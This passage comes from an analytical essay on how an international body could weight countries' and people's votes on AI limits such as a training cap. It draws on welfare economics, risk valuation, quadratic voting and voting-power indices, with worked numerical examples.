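Poverty can increase a person's stake before a body adds any extra weight for priority. Angell points out that when a government cuts public services, rich people can often buy replacements and poor people cannot. Similarly, a blackout in B might harm a banker with a private generator by one unit and a cleaner by eight.

It affects deaths and benefits differently. The table compares one person whose well-being is 100 with another whose well-being is 25, and treats death as a fall to 0. It includes plain well-being, its square root, and two definitions that Berndt Rasmussen derives from the idea that people should have enough, here with a threshold of 30. Under the first, a person has a stake of 1 if the decision moves her across the threshold and 0 otherwise. Under the second, her stake is the change in how far she falls short of the threshold.

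| Definition of a stake | Death of the person at 100 | Death of the person at 25 | Gain of 11 for the person at 100 | Gain of 11 for the person at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 100 | 25 | 11 | 11 |
| Square root of well-being | 10 | 5 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Crossing a threshold of 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortfall below 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

With square roots, the poorer person has almost twice as much at stake in a gain of 11 units, since her square root rises from 5 to 6 while the richer person's rises from 10 to about 10.54. But the richer person's death still counts for twice as much as the poorer person's, down from four times as much without priority.

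Stronger priority also cannot give deaths in B more weight than deaths in A, as long as death leaves both people at the same level. The function f rises with well-being, so f(100) − f(0) must be larger than f(25) − f(0). Taking the tenth root instead of the square root brings the ratio of these differences down to about 1.15, and more extreme functions bring it closer to one. Priority does give the people of B more weight for losses they survive, such as those from blackouts and theft. With the square root, a fall from 25 to 16 counts for 1, while a fall of the same size from 100 counts for only 0.46.

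If a body counts only people who cross a threshold of 30, it ignores the poorer person's death, because she was already below the threshold. Measuring how far each person is below the threshold would count her death and make the two deaths nearly equal. A threshold of 25 or lower would make them exactly equal, but then a gain of 11 would not count even for the poorer person, because she would already be at or above the threshold.

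A body must also decide how to combine priority with risk. *The social value of mortality risk reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2014) distinguishes two methods. The *ex ante* method applies priority to each person's prospects, while the *ex post* method applies it to each possible outcome and then averages the results.

Suppose that lifting the cap would give the person at 25 a gain of 11 units if she survived, but also a 20 per cent risk of death. Her expected well-being would rise from 25 to 28.8, so she votes to lift the cap if her interests depend on expected well-being. The ex ante method compares the square root of 28.8, about 5.37, with 5 and gives her 0.37 votes. The ex post method compares 80 per cent of the square root of 36, which is 4.8, with 5. By this measure lifting the cap is worse for her by 0.2, yet she uses her 0.2 votes to support it. The proof of the theorem fails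 if people vote this way, so a body that relies on the theorem should apply priority ex ante.

Giving priority to the worse off means giving more weight to benefits for poor people, and in Bostrom's models it is a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. But Bostrom considers only people alive now, and he stresses in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

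### Lives or life-years

If an AI limit affects survival, a body assigning votes can count each death equally or count the years of life each person would lose. Counting years gives young people more votes. Angell reaches a similar conclusion about elections in general.

Angell starts from Christiano's view that citizens' interests are so closely connected that each has about the same stake in everything a parliament does. This can be true only of people who live through its whole term. Someone who dies two years into a four-year term experiences about half of its effects. That alone would reduce the weight of very few people's votes, but parliaments also make decisions that their successors find hard to undo, such as Brexit. A 20-year-old will live with such decisions for much longer than an 80-year-old, so Angell concludes that people's votes should gradually lose weight as they get older.

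How quickly a person's influence should fall with age depends on how hard the decision is to reverse. Age would make little difference for a cap that comes up for review every year. It would matter much more for a decision to let a company publish a model that anyone can copy, since nobody could recall the copies.

Counting years of life lost would give younger populations more weight, but perhaps less than one might expect. If the average person in B is 25 and would otherwise live to 70, she would lose 45 years by dying now. If the average person in A is 45 and would otherwise live to 83, she would lose 38 years. B therefore gets about 18 per cent more weight per death. But a 25-year-old in A would lose 58 years, so she gets more weight than a 25-year-old in B, whose life expectancy is shorter partly because her country is poor.

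Angell considers the objection that age-weighting would further harm disadvantaged people whose lives injustice has already shortened. The proposed answer is to give everyone the same total number of votes over a lifetime, as Goodin and Tanasoca suggest. In Angell's example, Art lives through five elections and Bart through four, and each has 100 votes in total. Bart casts 40 in the first election and Art about 33. But equal totals don't suit a single vote on a cap, and a simpler remedy would be to assume the same life expectancy everywhere. Someone aged 25 in B would then also lose 58 years, and B would get about 50 per cent more weight per death than A.

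Older people can also have more at stake than younger people. If a cap delays a new treatment by ten years, someone aged 75 with eight years to live will never receive it, while someone aged 25 may not need it until long after the cap has ended. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery applies most strongly to people with little time left. Angell defends age only as a proxy for how long people will live with a decision and would accept a better proxy. A body deciding on AI limits should estimate the years each age group would gain or lose under each option, instead of reducing everyone's votes at the same rate.

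Another objection is that old people might care about what happens after their deaths, which would almost remove the difference between what someone aged 80 and someone aged 20 have at stake. Angell doubts that events after a person's death can harm them, because this would seem to require causes to work backwards in time. The philosopher Axel Gosseries worries that older people would lose self-respect if their votes counted for less. Angell replies that young people may lose it now, because they have no more power than others despite having much more at stake.

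Giving priority to people with less well-being over their whole lives, instead of at present, strengthens the claims of the young. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) show in *Fair innings?* that this gives a basis in economic theory for the "fair innings" idea that younger people have a stronger claim to protection because they have had less life. If two people would both live to 81, the one who dies at 25 loses 56 years and the one who dies at 64 loses 17, a ratio of 3.3 to one. If each life is valued at the square root of its length, the losses are 4 and 1, a ratio of four to one.

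This approach can also change how priority treats poor people's deaths, because it no longer assigns zero to everyone who dies. Suppose two people face death at 36 instead of 64, and one has four units of well-being a year while the other has one. Dying early would reduce the richer person's lifetime total from 256 to 144 and the poorer person's from 64 to 36. If priority is applied by taking the square roots of these totals, the richer person's death still counts for twice as much, 4 against 2. With logarithms, the two deaths count equally, because both people lose the same proportion of their lifetime total. If priority is stronger still, the poorer person's death counts for more.

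### Money values of life

Economists often compare deaths with income by using the *value per statistical life*. If people would each pay $500 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 1,000, the value is $500,000. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) explains that this value increases with wealth. It also increases with the risk people already face, since money is of less use to someone who is likely to die.

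If a body used these values to set votes, it would give less weight to deaths in poor countries. Suppose the value is $10 million in A and $500,000 in B. The value is lower in B because people there have less money to give up for safety, not because they care less about staying alive. Lifting the cap would raise each person's income in A by $200, for a total of $8 billion, and each person's risk of death in B by 1 in 1,000, for a total of about 10,000 deaths. B's loss would be valued at $5 billion, so the body would lift the cap. If it valued lives in B at $10 million as well, B's loss would be $100 billion and the body would keep the cap.

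Government agencies in the United States mostly use one value per life for everyone in the country. Using one value across countries can misrepresent what people want. If lifting the cap also brought each person in B $1,000, they would think it worth the added risk, which they value as a cost of only $500. At $10 million per life, the body would count the risk as a $10,000 cost to each of them and record a net loss of $9,000. It would give them 18 times the votes that their own net gain of $500 justifies, and they would cast those votes for lifting the cap.

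It would be better to convert each person's money into risk of death, at the rate that person would trade one for the other. Someone in A values $200 as much as avoiding a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, so the gain to all 40 million people there is equivalent to 800 lives. B would lose 10,000 lives, so the cap would stay. If the people of B also received $1,000 each, they would gain the equivalent of avoiding a 2 in 1,000 risk of death while taking on a 1 in 1,000 risk, so both countries would vote to lift the cap. This method assumes that a life matters equally in A and in B, which members could dispute openly. Comparing money values instead would count one death in A as much as twenty in B, though nobody had defended that ratio.

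## Getting the figures

The example uses invented stakes of one unit for each person in A and six for each person in B. A real body could estimate such numbers from official data, ask people to report them, or infer them from how people use a limited number of votes.

### What official data leave out

International organisations have published many figures on how AI affects different countries. Most compare a world with AI to a world without it, or describe how countries use AI now. A stake in a limit is narrower, since it is only the difference between having that limit and not having it.

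This matters most for poor countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that most of them can benefit by adopting existing AI tools and adapting them to local needs, without building frontier models. One example is a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones and costs about five dollars per student. The tutor would presumably keep working if a cap stopped companies from training larger models, so a country may have a lot at stake in AI but little in the cap.

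Figures on use show who benefits today. According to the World Bank, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* covers AI tools in general and puts use at two in three people in some rich countries and close to 5 per cent in many poor ones. A body that treated use as a measure of benefit would give few votes to people who might gain most from access. It would also miss the harm to people who have never used a chatbot but depend on a power grid that attackers can reach.

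Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2025) tried to estimate the benefits directly in *The Global Impact of AI*. They combined each country's exposure to AI, preparedness, and access to data and technology in a model of the world economy. They found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries.

It isn't obvious how many votes that difference should bring. Suppose AI raises an income of $50,000 by 4 per cent and an income of $1,000 by 2 per cent. In dollars, the richer person gains 100 times as much. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, she gains only about twice as much.

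The growth estimates are also uncertain. Kose and Stamm (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, trace much of the disagreement between estimates to different assumptions about, for example, how many tasks AI can help with and how quickly firms adopt it. They add that most studies cover the United States and other advanced economies. The figures are therefore weakest for the countries whose votes are most in dispute.

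Access to computing is easier to document. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Spending figures like this help identify who could build a model above a cap, but they don't measure what people in a company's home country would gain.

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, ranks countries by their readiness to use, adopt and adapt frontier technologies. Developed countries lead the ranking, though Singapore, China and India also do well. A low score suggests that a country will gain less from AI, but it doesn't show how much the country could lose. UNDP distinguishes a "capability gap" between countries from a "vulnerability gap", and B has both. The World Bank warns that old computer systems and a weak capacity to detect incidents leave countries open to cyberattacks.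 To work out a country's stake from this, an assessor would still have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed if the cap were lifted, and how much harm each would do.

The most detailed figures are about jobs. The first two rows of the table come from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), and the other rows combine those two in different ways.

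| Share of jobs | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could make the worker more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% |
| At risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Both added together | 32.9% | 20.7% |
| Difference, if a lost job counts as much as an improved one | +4.5 | +11.7 |
| Difference, if a lost job counts three times as much | −23.9 | +2.7 |

The same data can show either rich or poor countries having more at stake per worker, depending on how the body weighs lost jobs against improved ones, which no labour survey can determine. Rich countries have more at stake if the body adds gains and losses together, but poor countries have more if it subtracts one from the other. If losing a job counts as three times as bad as improving one is good, rich countries again have more at stake.

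Timing further complicates the comparison, because job losses may arrive before the gains. In *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026), Dawn covers a study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. Dawn reports that in developing countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while workers AI could help often lack reliable internet. Many people in emerging economies also work informally, without contracts or social insurance. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements finds large differences among these economies and warns that informal workers face more risk of automation with less protection.

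A body could use this evidence to set upper and lower bounds on a stake. It would then need its own study of each option on the ballot, covering the same people over the same years with and without the limit.

### Whose probability to use

Estimates of catastrophic risk vary far more than estimates of growth. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of forecasting on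 short-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

These answers predate the AI agents of 2026. They also concern the total risk from AI, whereas a voting body needs to know how much a particular limit would change that risk.

The body could adopt one official estimate, but small disagreements over that estimate might then decide the vote. B's six units per person came from a rise of 2 percentage points in the chance of a blackout that would cost each person 300 units. If the rise is only 1 point, each person has three units at stake and B loses. Both governments would know that the result changes at a rise of one and a third points.

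A danger that everyone shares creates a stranger problem, because people receive votes for it even if they don't believe in it. Suppose a global catastrophe would cost each person 100 units, and officials estimate that lifting the cap raises its probability by 5 percentage points. Everyone then has an expected loss of five units on top of the other effects. Each person in B loses 11 units, and each person in A loses four instead of gaining one, so A has 160 million votes and B has 110 million. If the people of A believe the estimate, everyone votes to keep the cap. If they don't, they vote to lift it and win, using votes they received because officials think they are in danger. If officials had found no shared danger, A would have had 40 million votes and lost.

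The body could avoid this by working out each group's stake from its own beliefs. A, which sees no shared danger, would have 40 million votes, and B, which accepts that the added risk is 5 points, would have 110 million. But a group would then gain votes by becoming more alarmed or more hopeful. If a campaign persuaded B's people that the added risk was 50 points, they would have 560 million votes, whether or not the campaign had any evidence. If A's people came to believe that a more capable model would bring each of them 20 units, they would have 800 million.

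Neither approach works well for extinction, which is another reason to take it out of the weighted vote and let members set a maximum risk by equal vote. Specialists would still disagree about which options exceed the maximum, but their disagreement would no longer change anyone's voting weight.

For dangers that fall unevenly, the body could publish the probability at which the result changes. If every credible estimate of the added blackout risk is above one and a third points, members needn't agree on a number. If the estimates fall on both sides of that figure, the body could take the median of a panel that both countries helped to choose. Blackouts, unlike extinctions, are common enough that the body could score the panel's forecasts after a few years and replace members who did badly.

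### Asking people

Asking people how much a decision matters to them draws on knowledge of their own lives that an assessor lacks. It also encourages them to exaggerate if their votes depend on their answers. If someone who reports ten units gets ten votes, she does best to report as much as she can, whatever she really has at stake. She faces no penalty for overstating, and she loses influence if she is honest while others exaggerate.

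A ceiling on reports does not solve this. If nobody may report more than ten units and everyone reports ten, A has 400 million votes and B has 100 million. Equal votes would give the same four-to-one result without the expense of a survey. If only some people exaggerate, the result is worse, because honest respondents lose influence to them.

Governments would have the same incentive on a larger scale. B's energy ministry knows more about its grid than any outsider and would gain votes by describing it as fragile. An inspector could check the equipment and how much B spends on protecting it. But low spending would be poor evidence of a low stake, since B may lack the money.

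Self-reports are more useful for finding effects than for measuring them. If thousands of people in A say they are waiting for a treatment that the cap would delay, the assessor should find out whether the treatment is real. The number of votes should then depend on what the assessor finds. A larger claim should bring closer scrutiny but no extra weight by itself.

Rules that tie weight to people's behaviour encourage a different kind of misreporting. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) studies a committee that votes on two projects and gives less weight in the second vote to those who won the first. In its example, four of five members would gain from the first project, one of them only slightly. If she votes against it, it still passes by three to two, and she keeps her full vote for the second project. If two of the four do this,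 the project fails even though four of the five members wanted it.

### Making people pay for extra votes

People have a reason not to exaggerate their stake in a question if voting on it leaves them fewer votes for others. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes* in 2005, which let people save votes from decisions they care little about and use them in later ones that matter more to them. A body could also put several questions on one ballot and let each person divide a fixed number of votes among them.

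Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed *quadratic voting*, in which the price of votes rises with the square of their number. One vote costs one credit, two cost four and ten cost 100, so the second vote adds three credits and the tenth adds 19. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people who think each vote equally likely to matter do best to divide their votes in proportion to their stakes. If every vote cost the same, they would do best to put all their votes on their most important question.

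Suppose a ballot uses this rule to decide whether to lift the cap and how to regulate AI in hospitals. Each person has 100 credits. Someone in B has six units at stake in the cap and none in the hospital rules, so she puts all her credits into the cap and gets ten votes on it. Someone in A has one unit at stake in the cap and 4.9 in the hospital rules, so she puts four credits into the cap for two votes and the other 96 into the hospital rules for about 9.8 votes. B keeps the cap by 100 million votes to 80 million, and A decides the hospital rules.

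This method, like any that gives people a fixed total, works only if they have something else to spend it on. If the cap is the only question, everyone buys ten votes on it and A wins by four to one.

Adding questions helps if different groups care about different ones. Flanigan and colleagues, who analysed a ballot of this kind, suggest pairing a vote on public transport, which matters most to people without cars, with one on potholes, which matters most to drivers. But drivers who live beside a planned transport stop may care a great deal about both. Adding a third question to offset this could upset the balance between the first two groups. For an AI decision that could ruin some people's lives, it would be hard to find a second question that mattered as much to everyone else.

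The analysis also assumes that voters have no idea how others will vote and that they report their preferences honestly. The people of B would know how A was going to vote. If they expected to lose on the cap, they might spend their credits on hospitals instead, and the totals would make it look as if they hardly minded losing.

When a decision is irreversible, saving votes for next time doesn't help. If everyone knows that a vote on releasing a powerful model will be final, people on both sides will save for it and arrive with about the same number of votes. Those who lose can't use their remaining votes to recall the model.

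Posner and Weyl's original version lets people buy votes with money, so it can work for a single decision. Flanigan and colleagues object that money may be worth more to poorer voters, who would then buy too few votes. If someone in B has six times as much at stake as someone in A, but a dollar matters ten times as much to her, she will buy only 0.6 votes for each vote the person in A buys.

In *Balanced Voting* (2015), Gersbach and Wickramage designed a system for irreversible decisions, such as whether to give up nuclear power. People vote first on the general direction and then on how to carry it out. Only those who sat out or lost the first vote may take part in the second. People who care little about the direction therefore have a reason to leave that choice to those who care a lot. In a large enough electorate, this produces more total well-being than simple majority voting or storable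 votes, provided that strong stakes are strong enough and weak ones weak enough.

For AI, the first vote could be on lifting the cap and the second on what safeguards to require. If A won the first, B's people would help choose the safeguards, but this would benefit them only if at least one option protected B's grid. Gersbach and Wickramage also assume that each voter is equally likely to lean either way, independently of everyone else. But everyone in A leans the same way on the cap, and they will turn up for the first vote and win it unless most of them care more about the safeguards than the cap.

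### How accurate the estimates need to be

If no voting system can reliably reveal stakes in a single decision, a body has to estimate them. Flanigan and colleagues show that even rough estimates can help a great deal.

The first example is a plan to allow taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In a simplified version, 10 per cent of residents are renters who might lose their homes without the plan, and each has 100 units of well-being at stake. The other 90 per cent are homeowners who would each lose one unit if their property fell in value. With equal votes, the homeowners reject the plan by nine to one, although accepting it would bring more than 11 times as much well-being. The ballots would be the same if each renter had a million units at stake. The worst-case loss under equal votes is therefore *unbounded*, meaning that however bad a result is, the same ballots could produce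 a worse one.

Weighting votes by stakes limits the loss under plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. With *m* options, the best possible total is at most *m* times the total under the winning option. The guarantee of a third with three options, described earlier, is one case of this result. Many other common rules still have no limit in the worst case, because they can elect an option that nobody ranks first.

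With only one number per person, no rule can do much better unless it leaves the choice partly to chance. Suppose half the voters rank keeping the cap first, doubling it second and abolishing it last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Everyone has one unit at stake between their best and worst options. Doubling might be almost as good as everyone's first choice or almost as bad as their last, and nobody can tell which from the ballots or the stakes. Picking doubling could therefore achieve almost none of the possible benefit, while picking either of the others could achieve only half. A rule that uses chance does better on average, since its limit grows only roughly with the square root of *m*. A body that would rather not settle an AI limit by lottery needs a separate weight for each pair of options or a ballot that records more than a ranking.

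Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026), in *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, found a similar contrast when a group has to rank all the candidates. There is no limit to how much voters can lose if nobody knows how much each voter cares about each position in the ranking. If the body knows this, a suitable rule keeps their total loss within three times the minimum.

If the body overstates some people's stakes by up to a factor of δ relative to other people's, the limit becomes δ times as large, and so looser. Only relative errors matter, so doubling everyone's stake changes nothing, but doubling one group's and halving another's makes δ equal to four. With three options, the winner is then sure to bring at least a twelfth of the best possible total, instead of a third. If δ is ten, the guarantee falls to a thirtieth, which is weak but better than none.

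These are worst cases, and it is often more useful to ask how large an error would change the result. In the housing example, renters win as long as the body gives each of them more than nine times a homeowner's weight. If it estimates the ratio at ten to one when the true ratio is 100 to one, renters still win, by 100 votes to 90. In the vote on the cap, B wins only if the ratio is above four to one. The true ratio is six to one, so the body gets the wrong answer if it understates B's relative stake by more than a third.

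Rough estimates are good enough when a small group has vastly more at stake than everyone else. They are much less reliable when the weighted totals are close, and the totals for AI often would be close, given how much experts disagree about the risks. In such cases, a decision-making body could default to the status quo, or to whichever option is easier to reverse, as long as it adopted that rule before seeing the totals.

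### Who sets the weights

Somebody has to choose the data, the probabilities and the rates for converting one kind of stake into another. Developer states know the most about frontier models but would gain from low estimates of the danger, while populations that bear only risk would gain from high ones. An independent office could make these choices, but the members would then compete to appoint its head.

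Heyd and Segal (2002), in *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*, would let the members set the weights. Before voting on an issue, each member divides the same total weight among the groups, and the body uses the average. For example, members voting on abortion could give women twice the weight of men, even if they had no idea how women would vote.

In one of Heyd and Segal's examples, a fifth of the population favours a proposal and the rest oppose it, the same proportions as B and A. Forty per cent of the population think only the smaller group should count, and would give each of its members a weight of 5. The other 60 per cent would give them 2.4 each, and 0.65 to each member of the larger group. The averages are 3.44 and 0.39, so the smaller group wins with about 69 per cent of the weighted votes. It would have lost under the weights that most people chose, but averaging gives more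 influence to extreme answers.

This would tempt people to give extreme answers, and Heyd and Segal mostly set strategic voting aside. If everyone in A and B gives all their weight to their own country, each person has a weight of 1, and A wins by four to one. To match the true stakes, each person in B should have a weight of 3 and each person in A 0.5. If B's people still give all their weight to B, B wins only if more than 25 million of A's 40 million people propose those fair weights, giving up their own majority.

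Heyd and Segal were writing about moral questions, on which people may be willing to recognise that others have a special claim. They exclude disputes over how to divide a cake, and a vote on AI limits would partly be such a dispute. A body with many members could remove the most obvious temptation by forbidding each country to rate itself, but allies could still rate one another generously.

The first vote also needs weights. Suppose everyone favours their own country. A gets 80 per cent of the final weight if each person's answer counts equally, but if each country's answer counts equally, A and B get half each and the vote on the cap is a tie. Either way, selfish voters carry the first round's weights into the second. Adding an earlier round to choose the weights for the first would raise the same question again. Heyd and Segal accept that voting "cannot be fully reflexive", because some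 of its rules must be in place before anyone votes. They also exclude the question of who is a member, which an AI body would have to settle before it could calculate an average.

For an international body, the regress would probably end in a founding treaty that fixed the method for estimating stakes and the way to challenge or change it. States would accept that method by joining, but they would have to negotiate it without agreed weights. A would be in a stronger bargaining position because it can go on building frontier AI if the talks fail.

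## Turning people's stakes into votes for states

The proportionality principle is about people, but in an international body governments would cast the votes. If everyone in a country wants the same result, the body simply adds up their stakes and gives their delegate that many votes. This is how A got 40 million votes on the cap and B got 60 million.

Most countries are less united. Suppose that if the cap were lifted, 30 million people in A would gain two units each, while the other 10 million, whose jobs the new models would replace, would lose two units each. A's average gain is still one unit per person, and B's 60 million votes still go to keeping the cap.

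| How A votes | Votes to lift the cap | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| A's people vote directly, in proportion to their stakes | 60 million | 80 million |
| A's delegate casts all their stakes as one block | 80 million | 60 million |
| A's delegate casts only the difference between the two sides | 40 million | 60 million |

If A's delegate casts all of A's votes as a block, the displaced workers' 20 million votes count against them, which reverses the result. If the delegate instead casts only the difference, the cap stays by 20 million votes, the same margin as in the direct vote.

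### The surplus behind a delegate's vote

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, developed this idea into a general rule. They looked for the voting weights that maximise expected total well-being when each country has one delegate and the delegates choose between the status quo and a change. The best weight for a country is the total net gain its people can expect if their delegate's side wins. If 62 per cent of a country's people favour a change, 38 per cent oppose it and each has one unit at stake, the net gain is 0.24 units per person. A country of 50 million would then get 12 million votes, or 24 million if everyone had two units at stake.

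The weight is an expected value because a founding treaty has to set it before anyone knows how people will divide on future decisions. A body that re-estimates stakes for each decision can instead use the surplus it finds for that decision.

The same calculation gives the threshold for a change. A change should need half the weighted votes if the countries that oppose changes typically have as much at stake as those that support them, and three-quarters if the opponents typically have three times as much at stake. A body with fixed weights could therefore require a large majority to lift an AI limit, on the grounds that the losers tend to lose more than the winners gain. A body that recalculates the weights for each vote shouldn't do this, because it would count the larger losses twice.

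### How fast votes should grow with population

Suppose one country has 100 million people, another has 1 million, and each person has one unit at stake. The right ratio between the two countries' votes depends on how much people within each country agree.

| How opinion divides within each country | Typical surplus among 100 million | Typical surplus among 1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person takes either side at random, independently of the rest | about 8,000 | about 800 | 10 to 1 |
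| Each person has a 51 per cent chance of following the national mood | about 2 million | about 20,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Everyone agrees | 100 million | 1 million | 100 to 1 |

When opinions are independent, people on opposite sides almost cancel out, as heads and tails do in a long series of coin tosses. The larger side's average surplus grows only with the square root of the population, so a hundred times as many people produce ten times the surplus. The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946, during discussions about the design of the United Nations. His aim was to give every person the same chance of deciding the result, and the same mathematics applies.

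A very slight shared leaning is enough to undo the square-root rule. In the second row of the table, the national mood shifts opinion by only one percentage point, but in the larger country that creates a surplus about 250 times as large as chance would. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) makes this point in general terms and argues that fully independent opinions are far from plausible, since people in one country share an economy, a culture and a location.

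Election results support them. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) compared winning margins with the number of voters in American and European elections. If people voted independently, a state with four times as many voters would have half the percentage margin. In presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, its margin was only about 20 per cent smaller. When Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings and shuffled congressional districts among the states at random, the square-root pattern appeared almost exactly. They conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair". If margins shrank with size as they did in those presidential elections, the country of 100 million should have about 48 times as many votes as the country of 1 million.

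The same contrast appears when delegates choose a level, such as the height of a cap. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, assume that the delegate in the weighted middle determines the outcome. If opinions are independent, the typical opinion in a large country is usually close to the middle, so its delegate needs less than a proportional share of the votes. If opinion divides along national lines, the large country loses this advantage and its votes should be proportional to its population. This similar result is reassuring because, like Penrose, they aim for equal influence rather than the largest total of well-being.

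### Shared dangers and divided gains

Catastrophic risk fits the proportional case. A long blackout may hurt a cleaner more than a banker, but both lose from it, so their stakes add together. Economic gain is closer to the square-root case, because a more capable model raises some people's incomes and puts others out of work.

But AI usually helps or harms whole groups of people together. Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of blocks of people who all agree, such as farmers or union members. If blocks are the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and its weight should grow roughly with the square root of its population. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and weights should be proportional to population. AI's effects on jobs seem closer to the second case, because bookkeepers and programmers work in almost every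 country. Even for economic gain, then, the best weights are probably closer to proportional than to the square root.

When a decision has both kinds of effect, a small risk that everyone shares can matter more than larger effects that help some people and hurt others. Suppose each of 100 million people independently gains or loses one unit through changes at work, and each also loses a hundredth of a unit because blackouts become more likely. The gains and losses from work mostly cancel, typically leaving a net gain or loss of about 8,000 units, while the greater risk of blackouts adds up to a loss of 1 million. The country's weight should therefore depend almost entirely on the blackouts.

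Barberà and Jackson's theorem also assumes that countries' interests are independent of one another. A catastrophe that could reach every country breaks this assumption. One delegate's vote would then be evidence about everyone's interests, and the best rule would no longer be a fixed number of votes for each country. This is another reason to let members set a maximum extinction risk separately. For smaller dangers, such as attacks on old power grids, a body can avoid the problem by estimating each country's surplus before each vote, since it can add up known surpluses whether or not they are related.

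### Giving large countries less than their share

With fixed weights, people in large countries win more often. Koriyama and colleagues argue that this justifies giving large countries fewer votes per person. They assume that people care how often decisions go their way, and that each further win adds less to their satisfaction.

Suppose a country of 30 million and a country of 25 million disagree on half of all decisions. If votes are proportional to population, the larger country wins every dispute, so its people always get their way and the smaller country's people get theirs half the time. If a person's satisfaction rises with the square root of the share of decisions that go their way, total satisfaction is highest when the smaller country wins a little under a quarter of the disputes.

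Koriyama and colleagues set each country's voting weight by multiplying its population by the value of one more win to someone who lives there. If every win has the same value, weights are proportional to population. If the people who win least have absolute priority, every country gets the same number of votes. Their model of the European Union falls between these extremes and assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the share of decisions a person wins. Even with the adjusted weights, a German would win 71 per cent of the time and someone in Malta 50 per cent. If our countries of 100 million and 1 million had those rates, their votes should be in a ratio of about 70 to 1.

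This is a reasonable argument for a permanent body that can't change its weights with each decision. It is much weaker for a single vote on a cap, where there are no later wins to share out. Giving smaller countries more votes per person is also a poor way to protect people who bear only risk. Nigeria and Bangladesh are large countries, so their people would lose votes along with Americans, while a rich country with few people would gain them.

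The argument also depends on countries voting independently. If several small countries always want the same thing, Koriyama and colleagues would treat them as one large country, which removes the case for giving each of them extra votes.

### Weight and power

Suppose four countries have 1, 2, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs four of the seven votes to pass. The country with one vote can never change the result. If at least two of the others vote yes, the proposal passes without it, and if fewer than two do, the proposal fails even with its support. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, points out that Luxembourg likewise could vote but had no influence in the forerunner of the Council of the European Union from 1958 to 1972.

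The *Banzhaf index* measures this kind of power. To calculate a country's index, you list every way the other countries could vote and count the cases in which its vote would change the result. In the example, the other three countries can vote in eight ways. The country with one vote changes the result in none of them, and each country with two votes changes it in four. Each of the larger countries therefore has a third of the total power.

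The method gives equal importance to every pattern of votes, as if each country tossed a coin. Petróczy gives an example in which one country has 20 per cent of the votes and 100 small countries share the rest equally. By the Banzhaf index, the large country has 74 per cent of the power, because the small countries' votes nearly cancel out and its own almost always decide the result. The Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often each country completes a majority when countries join a coalition in random order, gives it about 25 per cent. If the 100 small countries all wanted to keep a cap, a developer state in the large country's position could not remove it, because the others would have 80 per cent of the votes. Both figures would then overstate its power.

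Brighouse and Fleurbaey make weights proportional to stakes because their theorem requires it. They add that weights, unlike power, are easy to assign in any proportion. With two voters, either one has all the power or they have equal power, so no ordinary voting rule could give A 40 per cent and B 60 per cent. In larger bodies, it is hard to work out how many votes each member should have to produce a chosen distribution of power. *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (2012) explains that simple search methods often do very well but can't guarantee the best answer.

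Weights are the better choice for a single decision. In the vote on the cap, B has all the power and A has none, which is right because B has more at stake. But if the body kept the same weights for every decision, A would also lose when it had more at stake. Barberà and Jackson give an example in which weighting votes by population lowers expected well-being. Two countries have one person each and a third has three, all with independent opinions. With votes proportional to population, the third country decides everything, and the expected total is 1.5 units of well-being, compared with 1.75 under one vote per country.

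A body with fixed weights should therefore check its members' voting power as well as their weights. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, argue that if people in each country share even some of their opinions, equal influence requires each delegate's Shapley–Shubik power to be proportional to population, but not necessarily the delegate's weight. The difference between power and weight tends to disappear as the number of countries grows.

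Changing the voting threshold may be easier than changing the weights. For the International Monetary Fund's 191 members, Petróczy found that a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent would bring members' voting power closest to their voting weights. But at 58 per cent, only about a quarter of possible coalitions could pass anything. In an AI body, a higher threshold would also favour whatever limit was already in place.

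### Governments that do not speak for their people

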